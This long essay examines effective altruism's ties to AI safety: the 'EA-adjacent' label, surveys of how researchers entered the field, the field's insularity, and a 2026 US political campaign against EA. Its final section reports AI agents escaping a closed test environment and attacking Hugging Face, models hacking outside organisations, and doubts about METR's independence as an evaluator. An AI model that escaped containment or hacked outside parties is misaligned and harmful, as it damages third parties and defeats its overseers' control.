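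How evasive she was depends on what the reporter asked, and Wired did not print the question. "I don't identify with that terminology" is a direct answer if the question was whether she is an effective altruist, but it changes the subject if the question was how much EA influenced Anthropic. The article mentioned her marriage and Askell's alongside their answers, so people who read all of it learned about the ties from the journalist instead of from the two women. One commenter pointed out that a couple of remarks in one interview do not establish a pattern.

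Dario Amodei's denial is mostly a disagreement about a loose term. EA issues no membership cards, and signing the pledge is compatible with disliking the movement that grew up around it. (His opponents are on weaker ground when they call him one of its founders, since he was an early supporter of organisations that other people had started.)

Anthropic's candour about its own conduct matters more than what its leaders call themselves. Another writer on the EA Forum claimed that the leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push AI capabilities forward, then released models that did so without acknowledging a change of policy. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had published a long essay arguing that the growing risks of AI called for a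 slowdown. Investors don't need to know who signed a charity pledge a decade ago, but they might reasonably want to know how dangerous the company thinks its product is.

### "EA-adjacent"

People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" usually mean that they share some of EA's ideas, work or friends but do not call themselves effective altruists. One EA Forum author, writing after the Wired interview, said the label had spread since FTX collapsed in November 2022 among people who would previously have happily called themselves effective altruists.

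The author attributed this to a kind of trauma. Early members had watched student discussion groups grow into a global movement with more than $40 billion behind it, and then lose over half of that money and its most famous donor within a few days. Because EA was at the centre of their lives, they imagined everyone else was judging them for it, though most outsiders had barely heard of it. Prominent people began to avoid the term, and others copied them and described this as strategy. The author thought this was self-defeating, since anyone who asks about someone's ties to EA probably already knows something about them.

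The author also described a subtler evasion. Someone can privately decide that effective altruists are all ruthless calculators who would do anything for the greater good, and then sincerely deny being one, even though the person asking probably just meant the people who go to EA conferences and write on the EA Forum.

Few Americans in the surveys knew of EA or connected it with FTX, which supports part of this account. The account is weaker on Silicon Valley, where many people blamed EA for the attempt to remove Sam Altman. Someone looking for a job at an AI company in 2024 therefore had more reason to fear the label than someone outside the industry.

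Many who replied had other reasons for keeping their distance. One had supported EA since 2012 and had mentioned it in connection with work, but stopped before FTX failed. This person had raised concerns about racism in the wider community with CEA staff and other prominent members, and found their response very weak. Another reader disputed the facts behind the complaint. The first person replied that people leave because they feel their leaders have let them down, whether or not they are right.

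The same commenter suggested that FTX had affected others in this way. These people might think that EA's leaders knew about Bankman-Fried and kept quiet, or were incompetent not to know. The December 2022 survey of committed members gives this some support, since doubts about the movement's organisations and leaders were more common than doubts about its principles. People who still believe in the principles but not the leaders might well call themselves adjacent, even if nobody outside the movement had heard of FTX.

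Others in the discussion had reasons that had little to do with any scandal:

- **An older habit:** A British commenter said that many people in EA's fields had avoided the label before 2020, partly because the movement liked to describe itself as a question and not an ideology.
- **Confusion between factions:** An effective altruist may feel like an Episcopalian talking to someone whose only idea of a Christian is a Mormon. "Adjacent" saves a long explanation.
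- **Neutrality:** People discount a baseball fan's prediction that his own team will win. A researcher may worry that officials will discount her view of AI risk in the same way if she seems to belong to a side.
- **Actual adjacency:** One man had discovered EA through news of the FTX scandal. He gave 5% of his income to effective charities and had taken CEA's introductory course, but he had doubts about utilitarianism and had never been to an EA conference.

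A supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, had largely stopped identifying with EA because PauseAI welcomes people of all views and because much of EA seemed too close to the AI industry. This person still explained the connection and defended EA's principles when asked, which shows that someone can give up the name without being evasive.

Even honest people may not know why they avoid the label, so asking AI safety researchers why they dropped it may not reveal their motives. One commenter listed possible motives, including future jobs, status and the wish to be more persuasive, but could not tell which was strongest. They suspected that people tell themselves they are being strategic when they mostly want to avoid an unfashionable name.

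### Counting the people who left

These commenters were all still reading the EA Forum, so they can't represent people who left the movement completely. Surveys of effective altruists have a similar weakness. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey published on the EA Forum in which the average age was 32, about 69% were men and 70% leaned left. These figures describe people still close enough to the movement to answer its survey, which an AI safety researcher who had quietly stopped using the name would probably never have seen.

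To find such people, someone would have to start from a list unrelated to EA, such as people who have written safety papers or work on safety teams. If the only question were "Do you identify as an effective altruist?", the PauseAI supporter, the disappointed member from 2012 and an engineer who had never heard of EA would all answer no. Separate questions about past involvement, agreement with the principles, friendships and donations would distinguish them. A survey of rationalists would need separate questions too, since many people read LessWrong for years without calling themselves rationalists.

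### What the shared name provided

People who called themselves effective altruists used to give strangers some information about their motives, and suggested that they would not leave a job for a slightly better salary. Programmes such as MATS have replaced part of this information with tests of skill, and employers can ask for references. A good test shows whether someone can do the research, but much less about what they would do if their employer asked them to drop it.

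It was never very safe to assume that belonging to the effective altruism movement protects people from the temptations of money and power. In the argument about Anthropic, one commenter doubted that it does, noting that several effective altruists besides Bankman-Fried had been involved in the FTX scandal. He compared membership to a flu vaccine, which is worth having but doesn't let you stop taking precautions. Another reader still thought that devotion to a cause, together with constant warnings about bias, was the best protection available, and that FTX would have gone differently under a more honest leader. On either view, an AI company needs outside checks however sincere its founders are, but Anthropic's prospectus leaves a great deal up to them.

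People who no longer call themselves effective altruists still use the movement's vocabulary. They argue about probabilities of catastrophe and about which problems others neglect, and newcomers pick up these habits from courses without learning where they came from. Anthropic's donation-matching scheme encourages giving, as Giving What We Can does, but employees choose the charities themselves.

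Friendship and moral support are harder to replace. The member who had joined in 2012 had seen EA as the only community whose values they trusted, and found it emotionally exhausting to pull away. Most people can find company at work, but colleagues are a less reliable source of support for someone who comes to believe that the work is dangerous. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". AI safety has no equivalent of the professional body, independent of the hospital, that a doctor could turn to. Many researchers' professional ties are to the companies they might need to criticise or to programmes that rely on a few donors. A movement outside those companies can still offer a researcher in that position friends and perhaps a grant, if enough people are willing to belong to it.

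## Where newcomers to AI safety came from, before and after

A grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team thinks that before 2023 many more of the people doing useful AI safety work came in through EA, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly (*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 2026). The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include many of the field's courses, fellowships and student groups, so the grantmaker has seen many newcomers. But the view is an impression, and the surveys that might confirm it mostly describe people who arrived before 2023.

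### What the surveys found

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them working on long-term risks or interested in doing so. The survey was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good. It asked how respondents had first learned about EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas, which usually meant rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, sorted the answers by hand. Half the respondents had encountered the ideas by the age of 20, and the median year of first encounter was 2015. Someone they knew had played a part in 36% of cases, while only about 4% had first heard of the ideas in a class.

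Respondents also named what had most increased the good they expected to do. On one measure, organisations got about 40% of the credit, particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. 80,000 Hours, CEA, EA groups and the Future of Humanity Institute did well on every measure, as did the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about charity inspired much of EA.

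In a survey two years before FTX collapsed, respondents reacted negatively to rationalist organisations and writings more often than to others, though some of the rationalist ones had also helped a great many respondents. The survey probably understates the dislike, because people whom the rationalists had put off completely were unlikely to answer it.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, researchers, policy specialists and promising beginners. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list. The table sorts the main answers by route, but only roughly, since Bostrom's readers included many rationalists and effective altruists.

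| Route | Influence | Share naming it |
|---|---|---|
| EA or AI safety | University groups | 25% |
| EA | 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA | EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| EA | Writing by MacAskill / Singer / Ord | 5% / 4% / 4% |
| Rationalist | Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Rationalist | Lightcone, including LessWrong | 5% |
| Rationalist | Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |
| Academic | Bostrom's writing / Future of Humanity Institute | 4% / 3% |
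| AI safety programmes | Redwood Research / MATS / AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 3% / 2% / 2% |

Few respondents mentioned the programmes with neutral names. Six named MATS, and five named the online course that became BlueDot's. Both have grown so much since then that the same survey would probably produce very different results today. According to the 2026 post, the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, and Open Philanthropy found some of its respondents through the organisations it was trying to assess. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, and about 60% of them named something its team was funding, which reflects well on the funder.

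The only long-running survey series that covers the years before and after FTX's collapse is about EA rather than AI safety. In it, Rethink Priorities regularly asks effective altruists, "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" In the *EA Survey 2019*, 14% of 2,137 respondents said from a personal contact, and 9.6% each said LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,912 people who answered the question in the *EA Survey 2020*, 16% named a personal contact and 13% named 80,000 Hours. By 2024, those shares had reached about 18% and 16%.

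In 2014, LessWrong was the largest source of newcomers to EA, at 39%. It lost most of that importance before 2019, before FTX's problems were publicly known. The EA and rationalist communities separated partly because EA had found other places to recruit.

The series can't show how many people now reach AI safety without going through EA, because those people may never see the survey and couldn't answer its question. A survey of LessWrong's readers has the same limitation. No public series has used the same question before and after 2022 to track how people in AI safety got there.

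### One person, several answers

Even a good data series on where newcomers came from would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of several people whose stories appear in the 2026 post, read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at school. He did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through EA, around 2020. While doing a doctorate in physics, he helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland, and he later joined the first MATS trial.

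| Question | Kidd's answer | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you first meet these ideas? | Yudkowsky's fan fiction and LessWrong | Rationalist |
| What persuaded you that powerful AI might come soon? | Effective altruism | EA |
| What was the most important influence on you? | His university's EA group | EA |
| What started your career in the field? | The research phase of MATS | AI safety programme |

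Kidd ranked his influences, and the first four were the EA group, Ord's book *The Precipice*, a workshop in Berkeley, and the fan fiction. MATS, which he now runs, came fifth for its reading group and seventh for its research phase. He would have left it off a form with only four spaces, such as Open Philanthropy's in 2023.

Catherine Brewer, who makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours while searching the internet for career advice before university. She then joined Oxford's EA group, and someone in the group told her to apply for a summer research fellowship, which she did. If the fellowship had asked how she heard about it, she could have honestly answered "a friend", and her answer would not have shown EA's role.

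Researchers have to make similar choices when they sort answers. Rose counted a friend as the source only if the friend had been central to the story, which applied to about 26% of respondents instead of 36%. If a friend had only mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent had then spent months on LessWrong, he counted the source as rationalist.

Survey results also depend on where the respondents come from. In 2024, 8.4% of effective altruists surveyed said they had first heard of EA from Scott Alexander's blog, nearly double the share in 2022. But many of them had reached the survey through a link on that blog, and without them the figure was 4.6%. For one of its user surveys, 80,000 Hours had team leaders write to people their programmes had affected. This is a sensible way to collect success stories, but it can't show how important 80,000 Hours is to the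 field. Many respondents also missed the question about how they had first heard of the organisation, possibly because of a fault in the form.

Another problem is that training programmes know most about the people they accepted. If MATS prefers applicants with research experience, its fellows will seem to have come through universities, whatever first interested them in AI. A programme could learn much more by asking every applicant, including those it rejects, the same three questions each year: where they first heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, what made them consider working on it, and who told them about the programme.

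### How people react to the names

Newcomers' stories can't show how many people saw the words "effective altruism" and went no further. Rethink Priorities approached this question by testing the words on the public in three pilot studies. Funding came through the crowdfunding site Manifund and from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $88,240.

In the first study, about 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each presented with a randomly assigned description that was either moderate or more controversial. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction. Controversial descriptions generally did worse, and the difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. For pandemics there was no visible difference, although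 the controversial description warned of "the destruction of humanity". People evidently accept talk of the end of the world in some contexts, so the old advice to keep existential risk off student posters looks less certain.

The second study tested names and ideas separately by splitting about 2,100 Americans into three groups of roughly equal size. One rated only names, such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", another rated only descriptions of the ideas, and the third saw both. Most names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the better-liked names, while "existential security" did poorly. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, so people disliked the idea as well as the word.

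The third study is the most useful for understanding recruitment to AI safety. About 1,200 British adults read names with short descriptions and rated them from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). The researchers estimated how likely a person was to prefer one item to another, with 50% meaning no difference.

| Item | Average rating | Chance of preferring AI safety to it |
|---|---|---|
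| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective altruism and effective giving both scored roughly a third of a point below AI safety, and longtermism scored more than a point below it. Users of Manifold, a prediction market, had wrongly bet that the British public would like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction, and that it would like effective giving more than AI safety.

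An organiser choosing a name could reasonably conclude that "AI safety" does not make a group less popular and that "longtermism" is best avoided. The results also support the student organisers who voted in 2024 to mention catastrophic risk openly. They give less support to the idea that "effective altruism" repels people. The public liked it about as much as action on climate change, and younger people, who make up most of the audience for student groups, tended to like it more than older people did. The gap in popularity is too small to predict the five-to-one ratio in applications at MIT, though MIT students are not typical of the British public.

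But a course needs only a few dozen people who care enough to give up their evenings, and a name that doesn't interest most readers might still attract more such people than a name everybody finds pleasant. Each person in the third study also rated every item, which encourages comparisons that a student looking at one poster wouldn't make. The researchers said their samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and advised against drawing strong conclusions yet. They planned to show people realistic advertisements with different wording and measure how many signed up. They also said they did not want anyone to use such tests to disguise their own beliefs.

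The participants in these studies were not choosing a career. A machine-learning researcher who followed the OpenAI board crisis may react to "effective altruism" differently from someone who has just read a favorable one-sentence description of it.

### Who found it easier to get in

Students of machine learning have probably gained most from the newer routes. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, before it had an AI safety club, he received a copy of *The Precipice* and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Adam Kaufman, another Harvard student, joined a reading group that the new club ran on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. He made most of his close friends there, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, and went to work for Redwood after a spell at MATS. Kaufman could start with the technical subject, but he still needed personal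 contact with people in the field. He said that being around people who planned careers in AI safety was "probably necessary" for him to consider one seriously.

More students can now find a way to apply, but a much smaller share of applicants get in. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Excluding unfinished applications, the 2025 figure is about 7%. A talented student who had not yet produced any research had a better chance of getting in in 2022, provided she had heard of the programme.

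Mid-career professionals have gained less. In 2023 MATS said that about a tenth of its participants had already finished a doctorate and were doing research, and that it wanted more such people. It had been relying on the rest of the field to reach them, but the field did not seem to be doing so. That summer MATS advertised more widely, with a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected this to bring in weaker applicants on average, but at that point had seen no great influx from either source. It also advertised more to AI safety student groups, which would bring in more students.

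ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches programmers the machine-learning skills used in safety research. For its September 2025 course, it received about 280 applications and taught 27 people, including six software engineers, three data scientists and a cybersecurity specialist. The organisers noticed that undergraduates were doing unusually well in the selection process, and they took four, up from one in the previous course. Participants ranged in age from 18 to 53.

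In 2026, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker was still asking for someone to run programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-career professionals. One commenter questioned whether such people should switch to AI work. The commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their experience, and didn't see why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should give it up. Another reader knew two doctors with backgrounds in public health who were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Experienced people have more to lose by switching than students do, and two successful doctors don't show how often the switch works out.

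The older routes strongly favored people at a few famous universities. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the benefit that respondents attributed to EA groups of every kind. Online courses and open applications should help people who study elsewhere. ARENA's 2025 participants included people from Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea, though they still had to come to London for the course. Most American universities on Chin and Rodskog's list of 100 had no AI safety group.

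Replacing personal contacts with open advertising may have mixed effects on diversity. In *EA Survey 2022*, 30.2% of women and non-binary people had first heard of EA from someone they knew, compared with 18.4% of men. If AI safety is similar, recruiting less through friends could mean reaching fewer women. But in 2024, 22% of effective altruists who were not white had discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of white ones. A public website may be most useful to people whose friends have never heard of the subject. These figures describe EA, so AI safety programmes would have to check whether the same is true of their own applicants.

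People who came for the philosophy have lost the most. They could once spend weeks arguing about what matters before anyone tested their programming. The commenter on MATS guesses that its fellows now spend much more time on machine-learning experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than fellows did three years earlier. MATS had tried reading groups and workshops on strategy, but few people were interested. The commenter considered the shift good, and it probably is for someone who wants a job on a research team.

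But Kidd's list of influences is full of the older kind of reading. He credits Yudkowsky's fiction with teaching him "heroic responsibility", the idea that you should see a problem solved instead of merely doing your part. He also applied unsuccessfully to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and says the thinkers he read for the application have strongly influenced his work at MATS. The essays and books are still free or cheap, so a curious student can read them alone, but she is less likely to meet others who have read them unless her university has an EA group.

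### How closed the field remains

Changing where newcomers come from matters less if they all end up depending on the same few people. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how circles interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing ideas reinforced each other. Their study is best read as history, since most of today's newcomers arrived after the period it describes.

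Transformer's 2025 article argues that AI safety is still largely a closed circle. The same donors pay for training programmes and for the organisations that hire their graduates. Researchers publish on LessWrong or post papers before peer review, and many live with, date or are close friends with others in the field. A popular idea can therefore attract money and students before a sceptical outsider has looked at it.

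The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the influence of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to the subject reinvent existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic conferences. Transformer also cites a paper comparing research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with failed attempts decades ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and saw it too easily. The paper suggests that people who already fear rogue AI could make the same mistake, though it treats the danger as serious.

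Insiders have a reasonable defence. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Close personal ties also exist in academia, where colleagues sometimes marry each other. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the technology has moved on. Academic review is also unreliable in computer science, where overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

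AI safety still needs outside criticism. A slow review by someone with no stake in the result can catch a mistake that ten friends missed. Neutral names may help a little. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She also said that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia had no shortage of students. As more of those students become professors, the field will have more reviewers who don't owe their careers to it.

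The sources of funding have changed less. Coefficient Giving's largest grantees for recruitment and training include CEA, MATS and BlueDot. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this complaint about insularity. The article discusses Coefficient Giving and acknowledges the funding.

In April 2026 Transformer extended the argument beyond research. *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately kept the public out because its members thought a small group of clever people could prevent a disaster by talking to researchers, executives and officials. They also feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. Two years earlier, a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts had found that their main complaints about the field included "being too insular". The Transformer article describes a protest in San Francisco that March which drew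 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It proposes that campaigners start with voters' existing worries, such as jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks, and connect them to the loss of human control.

Many in the field have feared that issues such as jobs and surveillance would push extinction off the agenda. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thought that people's attention to present problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Polls about jobs and surveillance can't show whether extinction will drop off the agenda, since voters may worry about both present problems and extinction but press politicians about only one.

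A mass campaign and a training course also need different people. ARENA advertises in narrow channels, including 80,000 Hours' job board, AI safety groups on Slack and its own mailing list. It wants applicants who already know something about AI safety, because the skills it teaches are just as useful for making AI more powerful. That is a good reason to be selective, whatever one thinks of EA. But with such narrow advertising, a course with a neutral name still draws many of its students from places that effective altruists and their friends already read. The approach could also exclude a capable engineer who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe and would be well placed to find errors in the field's research.

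## The campaign against effective altruism in the United States in autumn 2026

People inside AI safety had long complained that the field was too small and that its members knew one another too well. In September 2026 the Trump administration and its supporters turned that closeness into a political accusation, blaming effective altruists for the growing alarm about AI. Some writers claimed that the movement had planned the alarm.

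### The warnings

The alarm began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures how capable and dangerous AI systems are, later investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and about 700 that had joined the attack. Anthropic's models had also hacked outside organisations during tests. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August asking both companies for an explanation and calling for hearings.

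On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a post on X that drew more than 170 million views. Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the companies and the government to coordinate on a slower pace. He also wanted each company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as an employee. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within hours.

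Some critics suspected the chief executives of courting investors before taking their companies public, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an October Associated Press story carried by WSVN.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

On 14 September Trump phoned in to a live event run by the podcast All-In, whose hosts include his adviser David Sacks, and told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". At about the same time the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind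 the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

A memo containing a longer attack circulated inside the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo obtained it and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, although AFP later called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of putting "shrimp over families". The memo listed Amodei and his sister among the people who had built the network. It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly tie any of these to Amodei.

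The line about shrimp goes back to research by Rethink Priorities on how much different animals' experiences might matter. On one reading of its estimates, 32 shrimp have the same moral weight as one human. DataRepublican, a Substack writer who publicised the figure, conceded that the researchers had been careful not to present it as a ratio of absolute worth.

Amodei's critics then prepared an unflattering briefing about him before a White House dinner, as Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*. Anthropic still joined five other companies in signing Trump's voluntary safety accord at the end of the month.

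Most of these accusations predated the summer's events. Sacks was already writing about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a $1 billion plot by EA billionaires had produced the public's distrust of AI. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups and their donors. The same year, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* portrayed Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, as an EA leader who placed like-minded people in and around government.

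In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* presented the refusal as an attempt by effective altruists to make rules for the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Forlini quotes the accusation without a date, but it fits the contract dispute better than the argument over a slowdown.

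Republican campaigners for AI safety came under the same suspicion. In a letter from the advocacy group Humans First, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins and that some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front for wealthy donors.

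Sacks and others therefore had a theory about EA and public fear months before the attack on Hugging Face. They could still be right about September, but they did not base the theory on what happened then.

Administration officials agreed more about EA than about AI. In May, Sacks had persuaded Trump to drop an executive order that would have required an extended government review of AI models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were unhappy with this and got a slimmer version signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. They kept meeting other officials almost daily to discuss possible safeguards.

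EA had enemies on the left too. A Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The New Republic complained that EA gave the very rich a moral excuse for collecting money and power, and that its ranking of good causes led some followers to trust a self-appointed elite. Neither complaint depends on who organised the warnings about AI.

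### How the maps work

In 2023, Politico traced the Horizon fellows' salaries to Open Philanthropy. The writers in 2026 traced grants in the same way, and also looked at past jobs, conference talks, forum accounts, marriages and shared houses.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, used most of the following details about METR's staff and history to connect it to EA. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, opened an account on the EA Forum in 2014 and founded an EA society at Exeter the next year. METR started in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had once roomed with Amodei. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation, is married to Christiano and used to work at Coefficient Giving. The newspaper also listed donors to Redwood Research, including Coefficient Giving and the FTX Future Fund, and mentioned that a Redwood founder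 had once dated a woman who later went to prison over FTX.

Some of these links matter much more than others. A donor who can choose whether to renew a grant has influence over the recipient. A marriage can be a conflict of interest if one partner has to judge the other's work. An EA Forum account matters less, because anyone can open one, and the former president of Columbia's EA group published his attack on such groups there. The newspaper even counted a former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, as a tie between a supporter of "Pacing the Frontier" and EA.

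The maps also support incompatible accounts of motive. In one, effective altruists spread fear to enrich an AI company, and in another they want to stop AI altogether. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety to the field that studied disinformation on social media, and criticizes METR for collaborating with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Others accuse METR of depending on Anthropic.

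DataRepublican argued that effective altruists want to control both AI development and AI safety, so a conflict of interest is part of the plan. By that reasoning, almost any tie between the two confirms the theory. The same post claims that effective altruists don't need to explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, because any probability above zero is enough for them. Some do argue from tiny probabilities, but METR and Redwood had just published 91 pages on how one group of AI agents escaped and what it did next.

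### One chain, link by link

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is central to the claim of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. The Stanford Review links it to Sam Bankman-Fried's money through Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that helped with the letter, and Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders.

| Link | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight helped with the letter | The letter credits Guidelight and Encode AI with "organizational support" | Documented, and disclosed by the organisers themselves |
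| Hedley has been involved in EA | The Stanford Review reports a forum account from 2015 and a talk at EA Global in 2016 | Contact with the movement a decade before the letter |
| Hedley worked for Longview Philanthropy | The newspaper gives the dates as 2024 to 2025 | A recent job at an EA-linked organisation |
| Longview received money from the FTX Future Fund | The newspaper gives $17.9 million; Kahn reported $15 million in 2022 | Documented, though the totals differ, and the fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley's job began |
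| Effective altruists planned the letter as part of a wider campaign | No message, plan or instruction | An inference |

If every reported fact in the table is accurate, someone with a long connection to EA helped to organise a letter about a danger that effective altruists have worried about for years. Bankman-Fried's grants add only his name to this. Anyone who claims the letter was part of a plan would also have to explain the 1,300 signatories, who worked for competing companies and had just learned what OpenAI's agents had done.

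The newspaper's evidence of coordination is stronger for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts, including that of Encode AI's general counsel, reposted him within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged some publicity in advance, and the people who reposted him may have known about the thread beforehand or may just have read the interview. But an employee who wants the public to hear his warning has good reason to speak to a newspaper first, and doing so doesn't mean he staged the crisis he was warning about.

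The argument about Congress is weaker. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had both taken donations from Anthropic and introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, so he had been working on the subject before the disclosure. The donations are a fair reason to examine what the bills would do for Anthropic, but the newspaper did not do this.

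### Can METR check Anthropic?

The critics had a much stronger case on the narrower question of METR's independence. Amodei had offered METR as an outside check on his company, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Such a check is useful only if the people doing it are free to report unwelcome findings.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, drawing largely on METR's own statements. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a shared research centre which also hosted some of those employees. Financial auditors face stricter rules, and an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff for the job. Anthropic could withdraw METR's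 access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. These objections do not depend on a secret plan or on any opinion about EA, and they would apply equally if the evaluators and the company's staff had met through something unrelated to it.

In a post on X on 14 September that called for a congressional investigation, Kevin Bass (2026) argued that METR cannot harm Anthropic without putting its own funding at risk. He said that Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures pays for most of the organisations around METR, so if Anthropic failed, the shares would lose their value and METR's backers would have less to give. Bass added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which backs journalism about AI, and so pays both for spreading fear of AI and for the proposed solution.

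The donated Anthropic shares exist and could be worth up to $7.7 billion. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify Bass's claims, cites a Forbes estimate that the stake is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May. Bass wrote that the shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not list Anthropic by name, so he may be right, but only if the stake is worth close to the $7.7 billion maximum.

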